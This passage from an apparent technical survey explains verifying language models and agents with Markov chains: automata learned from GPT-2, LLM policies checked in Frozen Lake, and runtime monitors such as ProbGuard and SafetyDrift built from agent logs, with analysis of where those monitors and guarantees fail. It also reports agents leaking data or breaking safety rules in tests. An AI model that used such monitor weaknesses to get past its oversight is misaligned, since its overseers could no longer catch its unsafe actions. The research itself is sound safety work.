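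Smaller cells would not solve this problem for a transformer. Its next vector also depends on the activations stored for earlier tokens, so two texts with identical middle-layer vectors can still continue differently. The method was better justified for recurrent networks, which store no such activations.

ReGA's chain describes how the network's vectors change as it reads text, not what it writes, because the answers in ReGA's 640 texts come from existing collections. The transitions also come only from harmless texts, so if a checker computed the probability of reaching a dangerous cluster, the result would describe ordinary conversations, not attacks. If no harmless text leaves a cluster, its transition probabilities are undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

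### Merging texts with the same future

The second method avoids this problem by merging texts only if they have the same future. It builds on the theory of machines that accept or reject strings, in which two beginnings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same verdict. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) states the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which a language has a finite automaton exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent beginnings. The smallest automaton has one state for each class. For example, the language of strings with an even number of *a*'s has two classes, beginnings with an even number of *a*'s and beginnings with an odd number.

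*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) extends this theory to language models. In the paper's automata, each state has a probability for every next token and for stopping, and each token leads to exactly one next state. Adding up the probabilities of tokens that lead to the same state turns such an automaton into a Markov chain that Storm or PRISM can check.

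Two texts rarely have exactly the same next-token probabilities, so the user chooses which differences to ignore. One option is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treat two distributions as equal if each token's probability falls into the same interval in both. Other options are to compare only the set of the most likely tokens, or only their order. Two texts belong to the same state if their next-token distributions are equal in the chosen sense and remain equal whenever the same continuation is added to both texts.

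The learner can't try every continuation, so it starts with none and adds them as needed. For example, suppose a model writes only the letter *a*, and the probability of another *a* cycles through 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The learner checks this probability after the empty text and after "a". Both values are 0.8, so it proposes an automaton with a single state. A test then shows that this automaton is wrong after "aa", where the model gives 0.3.

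The learner adds "aa" and finds a contradiction. The empty text and "a" look the same, but appending *a* gives 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The learner therefore adds *a* to the continuations it compares.

| Text so far | Probability of *a* now | Probability of *a* after one more *a* | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 |
| aa | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 |
| aaa | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

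The first and last rows are the same, so "aaa" returns to the first state, and the automaton is a loop of three states. Each wrong proposal leads to at least one new state, and there can never be more states than classes. Carrasco and colleagues prove that if the number of classes is finite, the learner stops and returns the smallest automaton that matches the model in the chosen sense.

Such a match can still hide large differences. With 100 intervals, the probabilities 0.001 and 0.009 count as equal. If a model had a 0.001 probability of leaking an account number at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one leak would be about 10%, but with 0.009 at each step it would be about 60%.

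### When a finite automaton exists

Carrasco and colleagues call a language model *regular* if it has finitely many classes, and prove that this holds exactly when some finite automaton matches it. A model with a hard context window is regular because there are finitely many possible windows. The learner would therefore stop eventually, but its automaton might have as many states as the chain over all possible windows.

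Whether a model is regular can depend on which differences in probability the user ignores. Carrasco and colleagues give an example of a model with no context window that writes only the letter *a*. The probability of another *a* is 0.4 after certain lengths with ever-larger gaps between them, such as 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and 0.6 after all others. Suppose the user divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treats probabilities in the same interval as equal. With ten intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 count as different. No finite automaton then matches the model, because the wait for the next 0.4 is longer each time and every wait needs its own state. With three intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 count as equal, and one state is enough.

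An earlier learning algorithm treated two probabilities as equal if they differed by at most a fixed tolerance, but this relation isn't transitive. With a tolerance of 0.15, 0.5 counts as equal to both 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.4 doesn't count as equal to 0.6. The learner must then group 0.5 with either 0.4 or 0.6. In one small example by Carrasco and colleagues, the first choice leads to three states and the second to two.

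The model with growing gaps shows that a tolerance can also make a learner miss an automaton that exists. A one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 differs from the model by 0.1 at every step, which is within the tolerance. But the model's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 differ by 0.2, which exceeds it. A learner that groups texts only if they remain similar after every continuation would therefore need infinitely many states.

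Fixed intervals avoid both problems because they form a *congruence*. Every text belongs to exactly one class, and adding the same token to two texts in one class gives two texts in the same class as each other. However, nearly equal probabilities can fall into different intervals, as 0.499 and 0.501 do when there are ten intervals, and this can add unnecessary states.

### Restricting what the model may write

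The learner has to try every token that can follow each state. For 100 states and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this takes at least 20 million queries. If the model may write only the ten digits, the minimum falls to 1,000. Many programs already restrict the model's output in this way, for example to make it fill in a form correctly.

In *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) learn automata from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A second automaton, the *guide*, specifies which tokens the model may write at each step, and the learner treats the model and the guide as one system. Forbidden tokens have probability zero, so the learner does not explore continuations of them. Skipping these continuations made learning about 24 times as fast as with the standard algorithm on randomly generated automata with about 1,000 states and ten symbols.

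Restrictions can also change whether the model ever stops. Carrasco and colleagues give an example of an automaton that always stops eventually. Keeping only the two most likely options at each step removes the option of stopping from one state, and 70% of runs then continue forever. A model checker could find this with a single reachability query.

The guarantee for the learned automaton depends on the test that compares it with the model. An exact algorithm can compare two known automata, but none is available for GPT-2. Carrasco and colleagues instead generate random strings from the proposed automaton and look for differences. If 1% of such strings reveal a difference, a sample of 300 still has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. Strings to which the automaton wrongly assigns a low probability will rarely be generated, so the errors that matter most for safety may be the hardest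 to find.

### What the GPT-2 automata captured

In the first experiment, GPT-2 completed "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and the program kept the two most likely for each. In the learned automaton, the man's fields were medicine (probability 0.57) and engineering (0.43), and the woman's were medicine (0.65) and business (0.35). When the program split the text so that words did not begin with a space, the fields changed to art and math for the man and art and engineering for the woman. A property such as "the model treats men and women alike" therefore has to specify the tokenizer as well as the model.

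The second experiment tested how closely an automaton reproduces the model. GPT-2 wrote decimal numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, and the learner had 30 seconds and used 100 intervals. Carrasco and colleagues then drew 10,000 numbers each from the model and the automaton, and found no statistically significant difference in their values or lengths. With samples of this size, their test can miss differences of up to about two percentage points, so the result supports estimates of common outcomes but not of rare ones.

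A larger set of tokens gave worse results. With all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens allowed and 300 seconds to run, the learner produced an automaton that reproduced the distribution of the first digit well, but finer tests clearly rejected it. Carrasco and colleagues don't give the number of states in their GPT-2 automata, although the one for the ten fields is small enough for them to draw in full.

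### Access, size and guarantees

| | Cells of activations | Learning by queries |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Activations and labeled texts | Probabilities of all allowed tokens after any chosen text |
| Texts that share a state | Those with nearby vectors | Those with the same future, up to the chosen differences |
| Size | 32 states for ReGA, 250 cells for Zhu and colleagues | About 1,000 states for random automata, not stated for GPT-2 |
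| Outputs covered | Any text | Ten fields, ten digits or 994 number tokens |
| Guarantee | None for unrecorded runs | A match in the chosen sense, if the final test is exact |

The methods also differ in the properties a checker can express. A query-learned automaton has a token on every transition, so a checker can combine it with a second automaton that detects a forbidden string. Wei and colleagues leave tokens out of their chain because the vocabulary is too large. Properties of that chain can therefore refer only to clusters, each labelled with an average over its texts.

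Learning by queries is therefore better when a component produces short output in a fixed format. The automaton describes the model's behavior after the prompts in the guide, such as the two sentences about training. If users can write their own prompts, each new prompt requires another round of learning.

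## Checking a model that chooses actions in a finite environment

If a language model only has to choose actions in an environment with finitely many states, the states can come from the environment rather than from an automaton learned from the model's text. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks models this way as they drive a taxi, cross a frozen lake and trade stocks. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process in the PRISM language and specifies a PCTL property, and Storm computes its probability.

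### From a state to an action

Three functions make up the policy. An encoder *I* writes the current state *s* as a prompt, the language model *f* answers, and a parser *O* turns the answer into an action:

π(*s*) = *O*(*f*(*I*(*s*))).

The tool starts in the environment's initial state and queries this policy for an action. It adds only the states that the action can lead to, with their probabilities, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. The result is a Markov chain. The tool extends an earlier program from *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which does the same for policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

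The size of the network doesn't affect the size of the chain, because the tool uses only one action per reachable state. The chain doesn't include activations or the wording of the answer. Two models of very different sizes produce the same chain if they choose the same actions, although the larger one may take longer to answer.

The chain cannot have more states than the environment, and it often has far fewer. The taxi environment has 8,576 states, of which a trained policy reached 252. But in a task where an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid, a trained policy reached a million states. At one second per answer, a language model would need more than 11 days to choose an action in each of them.

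### Frozen Lake

Frozen Lake is a standard test for reinforcement learning. An agent has to cross a grid of 16 squares from square 0 to a frisbee on square 15 without falling into any of the four holes.

| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (frisbee) |

The agent chooses UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. Because the ice is slippery, the agent may move in the chosen direction or slip to either side, and each of these three outcomes has a probability of about one third. If a move would take the agent off the grid, it stays where it is.

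The prompt contains these rules, a list of the holes, the number of the current square and an instruction to name one action. Only the square number changes, so there are at most 16 different prompts. The model's answers matter on only 11 squares, because the game ends in a hole or at the frisbee.

Suppose the model outputs DOWN on square 0. The agent can move to 4, slip right to 1, or slip left into the border and stay on 0. The tool therefore adds squares 4 and 1 and queries the model on them next. If the model also outputs DOWN on square 4, the agent can move to 8, stay on 4, or slip into the hole on 5. Once no new squares appear, Storm checks the chain.

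Because the agent can slip, the obvious move is often a bad one. Square 6 lies between two holes. Going DOWN, towards the frisbee, ends in a hole with probability two thirds. Going LEFT, towards the hole on square 5, ends in a hole with probability only one third, because both slips lead to safe squares. The trained policy in the COOL-MC paper chose LEFT on square 6, which was the only square from which the agent ever fell into a hole. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives 0.822 as the highest achievable probability of reaching the frisbee.

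### What the models did

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on an ordinary computer and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the probability of the bad outcome in each task.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
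| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Nearly all the time was spent waiting for the language models. Most runs took less than 35 seconds, and Llama's longest took 678 seconds, for 691 states of the stock market. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state, probably because it reasons at length before it answers. The trained policies took at most 5 seconds.

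On Frozen Lake, an agent that picks directions at random falls in with probability 0.986, so four of the five models were barely better than chance. Mistral's probability of falling in was zero, but its agent also never reaches the frisbee. Its chain has only four states, and an agent can visit exactly four squares without ever falling in only by answering UP on every square of the top row, which makes it slide back and forth along that row forever.

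The other zero probabilities have the same weakness. The taxi prompt doesn't mention passengers, and Gemma 3 avoided running out of fuel in a chain of 11 states, whereas the trained policy also completed two jobs with probability 1. A trading policy can likewise avoid bankruptcy by never buying anything. A property that combines safety with success, such as P≥0.8 [¬water U frisbee], would rule out policies that stay safe without completing the task.

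Newer models have done much better at similar tasks, though in a different role. Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the PRISM code of an environment and asked them to write the weights of a small neural network that chooses the actions. In Frozen Lake, the stock market and a taxi task with passengers, all 18 networks reached the highest possible probability of success before the models received any feedback from Storm. The results aren't directly comparable, because these models could plan a whole policy at once from the full rules. They may also have seen these public environments in training.

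Storm can compute the best policy for environments of this size without a language model, so the method is more useful for measuring exactly how well language models choose actions than for building controllers.

### The same prompt must get the same answer

The tool queries the model once per state, on the assumption that the model would always give the same answer. Gross and colleagues enforce this by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. They ran the models with Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Ollama's *Generate a response* documentation describes the seed as a way to get reproducible outputs. Gross ran each experiment three times because cloud models can give different answers even at temperature 0, for numerical reasons.

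A result obtained with a fixed seed also doesn't cover a product that draws a new seed for every call. Four actions on 11 squares allow about 4.2 million policies, and fixing the seed selects one of those the model might follow. A developer could avoid this problem by storing the checked answers in a table and using the table instead of the model. The networks in Gross's experiments also avoid it, because their weights don't change once the language model has written them.

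To check a model that samples its answers, the tool would need the probability of every action in every state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, show how to build the chain in this case. The probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ is

∑ₐ π(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a*, and *P* comes from the environment. If a policy chooses UP with probability 0.3 and UP leads to the next state with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06.

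Sampling actions from a policy can reverse a model-checking result. In an abstract version of Crazy Climber, a game in which a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, Gross and Spieker found a collision probability of 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it sampled. Sampling also increased the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960. In two other games, sampling did not change the results.

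For example, suppose the agent on the top row of Frozen Lake answers DOWN 1% of the time on square 1 and UP otherwise. Each visit to the square then has about a 0.3% chance of ending in the hole below. The agent keeps returning to the square, so the probability that it eventually falls in is 1 rather than 0.

For a language model, π(*a* | *s*) is the total probability of all texts that the parser turns into action *a*. If the model answers with a single word, a few next-token probabilities are enough to compute it. The 2025 version of the tool could not use these probabilities because Ollama didn't provide them then, but Ollama now returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. If the model reasons first, far too many texts lead to each action to sum their probabilities, and a method such as BEAVER could at best give a range for each action's probability.

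If nobody knows the probabilities, the checker can compute the worst case over all actions, but the result is often uninformative. When Gross and Spieker allowed every action in their games, the highest probability was 1 for all four properties they tested.

### What memory costs

The model's answer must also depend only on the current state. The prompt may leave out part of that state, as the taxi prompt does by giving only the position and the fuel level. The model then acts the same way with and without a passenger, and the chain represents this correctly. If the prompt also lists earlier squares, however, the model may answer LEFT on square 6 after one route and DOWN after another, and a chain with one state per square cannot represent both.

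The state must then include the remembered history. If the prompt shows the last three observations of a world with 16 states, there are up to 16^3 = 4,096 histories. The rules of Frozen Lake exclude most of them, because the agent moves at most one square at a time and the game ends when it reaches a hole or the frisbee. Only 96 sequences of three squares can occur while the agent still has a decision to make. Each additional observation roughly triples this number, so with ten observations there are about 205,000. Querying the model on all of them at one second per answer would take 57 hours, though a particular policy may reach only some of them. If the prompt contains the entire history, the chain becomes a tree, as in LLMChecker, and keeps growing as long as the game goes on.

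A designer can limit this growth by giving the agent a small, fixed memory. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) uses *finite-state controllers*, which have *k* memory nodes. One rule maps the current node and observation to an action, or to probabilities of the actions, and another selects the next node. Combining such a controller with an environment of *n* states gives a chain with at most *k* × *n* states. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9 but cannot tell three states apart. A controller with one node must go up with the same probability in all three states, but one with two nodes can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

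A language model could use the same design. At each step, it would choose an action and one of, say, eight fixed notes, and the next prompt would show only that note and the current square. Frozen Lake would then need at most 16 × 8 = 128 prompts.

Carr and colleagues extract controllers from recurrent networks by passing the network's memory through a layer of *B* units that can each be −1, 0 or 1, so a controller has at most 3^*B* nodes. They check the extracted controller, not the original network, so a user must deploy the controller.

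### When the environment or the parser is wrong

Even a perfectly repeatable language model without memory can fail if the PRISM model of the environment is wrong. In Frozen Lake, the best action is LEFT on square 4 and UP on square 1. Both actions push the agent against the border, so it can't slip into the hole on square 5. If the real ice isn't slippery, an agent that follows this policy gets stuck at the border and never reaches the frisbee, although its probability of success in the PRISM model is 0.822.

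A small change to the environment can change the result of a check. Gross checked the six networks that language models had written for a taxi with two jobs in an environment with three jobs. All six completed two jobs with probability 1. Four also completed the third with probability 1, but the other two never did. The original check couldn't find this failure because it ended after the second job.

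An error in the prompt, by contrast, may lead the model to choose badly, but the result is still correct for that prompt because the chain contains the choices the model actually made. Other wordings can give very different results. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to suggest safer actions for a cleaning robot whose policy ran out of energy with probability 0.603. Its suggestions lowered this probability to 0.406 when the prompt described the environment in general terms, and to 0.265 when the description was more specific.

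The parser is also part of the policy. If it cannot find a valid action in the answer, it can raise an error or choose a default action. If it chooses a default, the chain describes that default rather than the model's decision. DeepSeek-R1 avoided running out of fuel in a chain of only six states, but two of its answers were faulty, so the default may explain the result. The default must also match the rules in the prompt. The stock market prompt states that an illegal choice counts as holding, but Gross's version of COOL-MC replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. This would turn an impossible sale into a purchase whenever the trader can afford one.

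Restricting the model's output to a list of valid actions, which Ollama supports through a fixed answer format, would prevent most parsing failures. The restriction can also change which action the model chooses, so it has to apply both during the check and in the deployed system.

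## Estimating a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs

In Frozen Lake, the modeller knows the probability of every slip, but nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for an agent that answers email or edits files on a company's server. Developers of such agents usually have logs of earlier runs, and several groups estimate a Markov chain from these logs. The chain describes the agent and its environment together, so this method needs neither the network's weights nor a separate model of the environment.

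### From a log to a chain

In most of this work, someone first chooses yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation, called *predicates*. A program then replaces each step in the log with the list of predicates that are true at that step. Each different list is a state, so *n* predicates give at most 2ⁿ states. The program estimates the transition probabilities by counting moves between states, as with the cells of activations. Finally, a model checker computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

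In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. They define each state by whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen and the limit has passed. In their chain, the robot goes from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" to a state with the stove on with probability 31/184, or about 17%.

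Plain counting again gives probability zero to every move that the log doesn't contain. ProbGuard normally uses *Laplace smoothing*, which adds one to the count of every move that experts consider possible. If the log contains *nᵢ* visits to state *i* and *nᵢⱼ* moves from *i* to *j*, and *i* has *k* possible successors, the estimate is

(*nᵢⱼ* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + *k*).

Experts can also rule out moves, such as a crashed car reaching its destination. But smoothing can add risks that the agent doesn't have. If a state has four possible successors and 30 recorded visits, add-one smoothing gives an unseen move a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. In the resulting chain, a run that passes through this state 20 times has a 45% chance of making that move at least once.

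### ProbGuard as a monitor

ProbGuard, which Wang and colleagues earlier called Pro2Guard, uses the chain while the agent is running. Experts define the unsafe states and the facts for each domain. At each step, the monitor finds the current state and the probability that the run will stay safe from there, which PRISM computes from the chain. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor intervenes. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt, naming the rule, the current state and the risky move. ProbGuard stores the probabilities for all states in advance, so with 32 states a check takes less than 50 milliseconds.

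Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They estimated each chain from 30 runs.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

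Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 removed 94% of the unsafe outcomes but also 82% of the completed tasks. A monitor that stopped 82% of runs at random before they began would remove about 82% of both, so most of this safety gain comes from the agent doing less. Warnings were much more selective, removing 65% of the unsafe outcomes and only 20% of the completed tasks. But Wang and colleagues report no comparison with an agent whose prompt always states the safety rule, so it is unclear how much of the warnings' benefit depends on the chain.

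Wang and colleagues also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. Many traffic rules have deadlines. For example, a car must start moving within 10 seconds after the light turns green and the road is clear. A state that records only current facts doesn't show how much time is left, so they combined the chain with a countdown of 100 steps, each a tenth of a second long. The countdown has 103 states, including one for "no deadline running" and one for "deadline missed", so the combined chain can have up to 103 times as many states as the original.

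The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%, so an alarm did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones. Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

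### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent observations that is always enough to estimate a probability. To be within ε of the true value with confidence 1 − δ, it asks for

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the probability of a single transition to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 3.689 / 0.005, or 738, visits to the state it leaves. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445 visits. If that state accounts for 1% of all steps and a run has eight steps, 738 visits take about 9,200 runs. Estimating one transition from each of 32 states to within 0.05 takes 1,431 visits per state, because the 5% chance of missing that margin has to cover all 32 estimates together.

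Small errors also accumulate over a run. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. If the estimated and true distributions of the next state are within 0.01 of each other by this measure in every state, the error in any 50-step probability is at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. A more careful calculation lowers this bound to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.395. The error reaches this bound if the agent never leaks but the chain gives a leak a probability of 0.01 at every step, because the estimated probability of a leak within 50 steps is then 0.395 instead of 0. With errors of 0.05 per step the bound is 0.92, so 738 visits per state guarantee almost nothing about a run of 50 steps.

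Hoeffding's inequality gives looser bounds than necessary for rare events. If none of 738 visits led to a leak, the probability of a leak is below about 0.4% per visit with 95% confidence. Over 50 such visits, the probability of at least one leak could still be as high as 18%.

Wang and colleagues give a *probably approximately correct* guarantee for a whole chain instead of one transition. With 95% confidence, the checker's computed probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true probability. For one reachability property chosen in advance, this takes between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving tests. A stronger guarantee that covers all CTL properties at once takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs in the household tests. It is infeasible for driving because the number of observations needed grows with the square of a factor that measures how much errors in the transitions can be amplified.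 This factor is between 10^7 and 10^8 for driving, since the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time.

With only 30 runs per chain, neither guarantee applies to the results above, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An event that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of never appearing in 30 runs. The household agent also ran at temperature 0, so its 30 runs may have been very similar. Any such estimate describes the agent and its users only as they were when the developer recorded the runs.

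The guarantee for a single property is easy to obtain because estimating the chain is then no harder than counting failures. Suppose 80 runs of the letter-writing assistant contain 100 drafts, of which 70 led to approval, 20 to another draft and 10 to a leak. These counts give the same chain as in the original example, with a leak probability of 0.125, which is also the share of runs that leaked (10 of 80). The two figures always agree if all runs start in the same state, every run continues to a final state, and the program uses plain counts. This holds even if the Markov property fails. The chain is therefore unnecessary for estimating how often a new run leaks. It is useful for estimates that can't be read off the share of leaking runs, such as how risky the middle of a run is or what happens in longer runs, but these depend on the Markov property.

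### When one state hides two situations

Suppose an agent answers customers' emails, and the chain has a single state for "about to send a reply". In half the runs, a confidential file is open throughout, and each reply has a 0.4 probability of revealing the file's contents. In the other half, there is no such file and no risk. The chosen facts do not include whether the file is open.

The average risk of a leak in the first reply is 0.2. A chain that uses this value for every reply gives a probability of 1 − 0.8^20, or 98.8%, for a leak within 20 replies. The true probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^20), or about 50%, because the half of runs without the file never leak. The chain overestimates the risk because it in effect decides at random, before each reply, whether the file is open.

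The estimate changes if a program counts all replies in the log, not only the first ones. Suppose each recorded run ends after a leak or after 20 replies. Each run without the file then contributes 20 harmless replies, while each run with it contributes 2.5 on average and nearly always ends in a leak. The estimated risk per reply is 1/22.5, or about 0.044. This implies a 60% risk of a leak within 20 replies, which is closer to the truth, but a 4.4% risk on the first reply, where the true risk is 20%. If the runs instead end after a leak or after five replies, the estimated risk is 0.126 per reply and 93% within 20 replies. Recording more runs of the same length would not correct any of these figures.

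Adding a "finished" state after the twentieth reply corrects the chain's estimate at the start of a run to 50%, for the same reason as in the letter example, but the estimate is still wrong later in the run. After ten harmless replies, the file is almost certainly not open, and the true probability of a leak in the remaining ten is about 0.6%. The chain's estimate is still 50% because the chain is in the same state as at the start. A monitor that relied on this chain would either interrupt every run immediately or never interrupt any.

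The simplest fix is to add the missing fact to the state. With separate states for "file open" and "file not open", the risks are 0.4 and 0, and the chain is right at every point in the run. But the modeller then needs 738 visits to each state, or 1,476 in total. Each further yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten more facts can multiply the data needed by 1,024.

If the log doesn't show whether the file is open, the agent's history can partly substitute for it. Suppose the state also contains the number of harmless replies so far. The risk that the next reply is harmful is 0.2 at first, 0.15 after one harmless reply, 0.11 after two and 0.03 after five. A chain with 20 such states gives the correct 50%, as well as the correct 0.6% after ten harmless replies. Only about half of all runs reach the twentieth reply, so 738 visits to the last of these states require about 1,476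 runs.

A more general way to add history is to include the previous state in the current one, which makes a *second-order* chain. With 32 states there are 1,024 pairs, and visiting each pair 738 times takes about 756,000 steps even if all pairs are equally common, compared with about 24,000 for the original 32 states. It also wouldn't help the email agent, because the state before "about to send a reply" is nearly always the same.

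Persistent contexts also reduce the effective sample size. Twenty replies from one run all share the same open file, so they aren't independent and can't be counted as twenty observations in Hoeffding's inequality.

### Merged contexts in real logs

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) found a merger of this kind in recorded runs. They ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 tasks in a simulated workplace. They describe the agent's state by the most sensitive data it has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules assign each of the 60 combinations to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

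In the chain for all tasks together, an agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. The mild level has an unexpectedly higher risk because it occurs mostly in tasks that involve sending messages, where the risk from that level is 85.1%. In system administration and debugging, the risk is below 5% from every level. The combined figure of 46.3% is therefore far too low for the first group of tasks and far too high for the second. Dhodapkar and Pishori solve this by estimating a separate chain for each of four task types, which is equivalent to adding the task type to the state.

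The monitor detected 36 of 38 violations in the test runs and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs. But the task type alone could explain these results. All 100 runs of communication tasks and 80 of 100 runs of data-handling tasks contained a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157 runs. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling run would catch 180 of the 186 violations and falsely flag 20 of the 171 safe runs. Since the test set had the same proportions as the whole, this rule would get the same score as the monitor. The chain may still help decide when to raise the alarm, which came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

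The violation rates may be too high. The labels depend on which tools the agent used, so an email sent after the agent had read sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent had removed that data. The chain also has no state for a finished task, so its runs never end and it gives every agent a probability of 1 of eventually violating the rules.

### Testing whether the log fits a chain

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the Markov property by checking whether earlier states help to predict the next one. Predictions from the current state alone were right 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous state raised this to 81.6%, and adding one more raised it to 83.6%. A chi-squared test, which measures whether such differences could be due to chance, rejected the Markov property (*p* < 0.001). They still kept the simpler chain because a 25-state monitor that also used the previous risk level got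 the same score on the test runs. The matching score is weak support for the simpler chain if the task type alone can produce it.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) requires the chain to pass a test of this kind before it is used. Its program, TraceToChain, groups recorded steps by features such as the type of tool, error codes and retries, then estimates a chain in which every run ends in "success" or "failure". For example, if an agent has one intermediate state from which it succeeds with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.05 at each step, it eventually succeeds with probability 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. Its probability of success within *d* steps is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75^*d*), which is 0.61 for *d* = 5. The program also gives a range for each probability in the chain. In one example, the estimated probability of succeeding directly after a retry is 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to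 9.2%.

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the number of steps in successful runs in the log and in the chain by finding the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The second compares the chain with a second-order one using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), 2*k* − 2ℓ, where *k* is the number of free probabilities and ℓ is the logarithm of the log's probability under the model. A lower AIC is better. With five intermediate states and two outcomes, a second-order chain has 150 free probabilities instead of 30, so its AIC is lower only if it increases ℓ by more than 120.

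The two tests together accepted all 30 artificial logs from a true Markov chain and rejected all 15 from a second-order chain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone rejected none of the 15, so a chain can reproduce the timing of success well and still have the wrong transitions. On seven further sets of artificial runs, the estimated chains predicted the share of successes at each step to within 0.053. Because all these runs came from computer-generated chains, the results show that the program can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one.

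The tests would also miss the problem with the email agent, because a second-order chain fits its runs no better than a first-order one and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only successful runs. Comparing when failures happen would reveal the problem. Of the agent's actual leaks within 20 replies, 40% happen on the first reply, compared with about 7% in the chain with a leak risk of 0.044 per reply.

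Repeated attempts at the same task can reveal hidden contexts too. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others, that probability is 50% for a task picked at random. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends checking for such a gap before treating the attempts as independent.

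Another test compares one-step and two-step transitions. In a Markov chain, squaring the one-step transition matrix gives the two-step probabilities (the Chapman-Kolmogorov relation). The email agent has a 0.2 risk of a leak on its first reply. If the risk were the same on the second, 64% of runs would get through both replies without a leak, but 68% do. This error is small compared with the one after 20 replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,153 runs are enough to measure the 68% to within 4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

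*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this test to states decoded from reasoning models. The two matrices were closer to each other for the original sequences than for randomly shuffled ones. This is weak evidence for the Markov property, because a shuffled sequence has no memory and so also satisfies the relation, apart from sampling noise. In most runs, a first-order chain also scored better than a second-order one on a criterion similar to the AIC. Such criteria favour the simpler model when there is little data, so this result doesn't rule out longer memory either.

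### Learning the facts from the log

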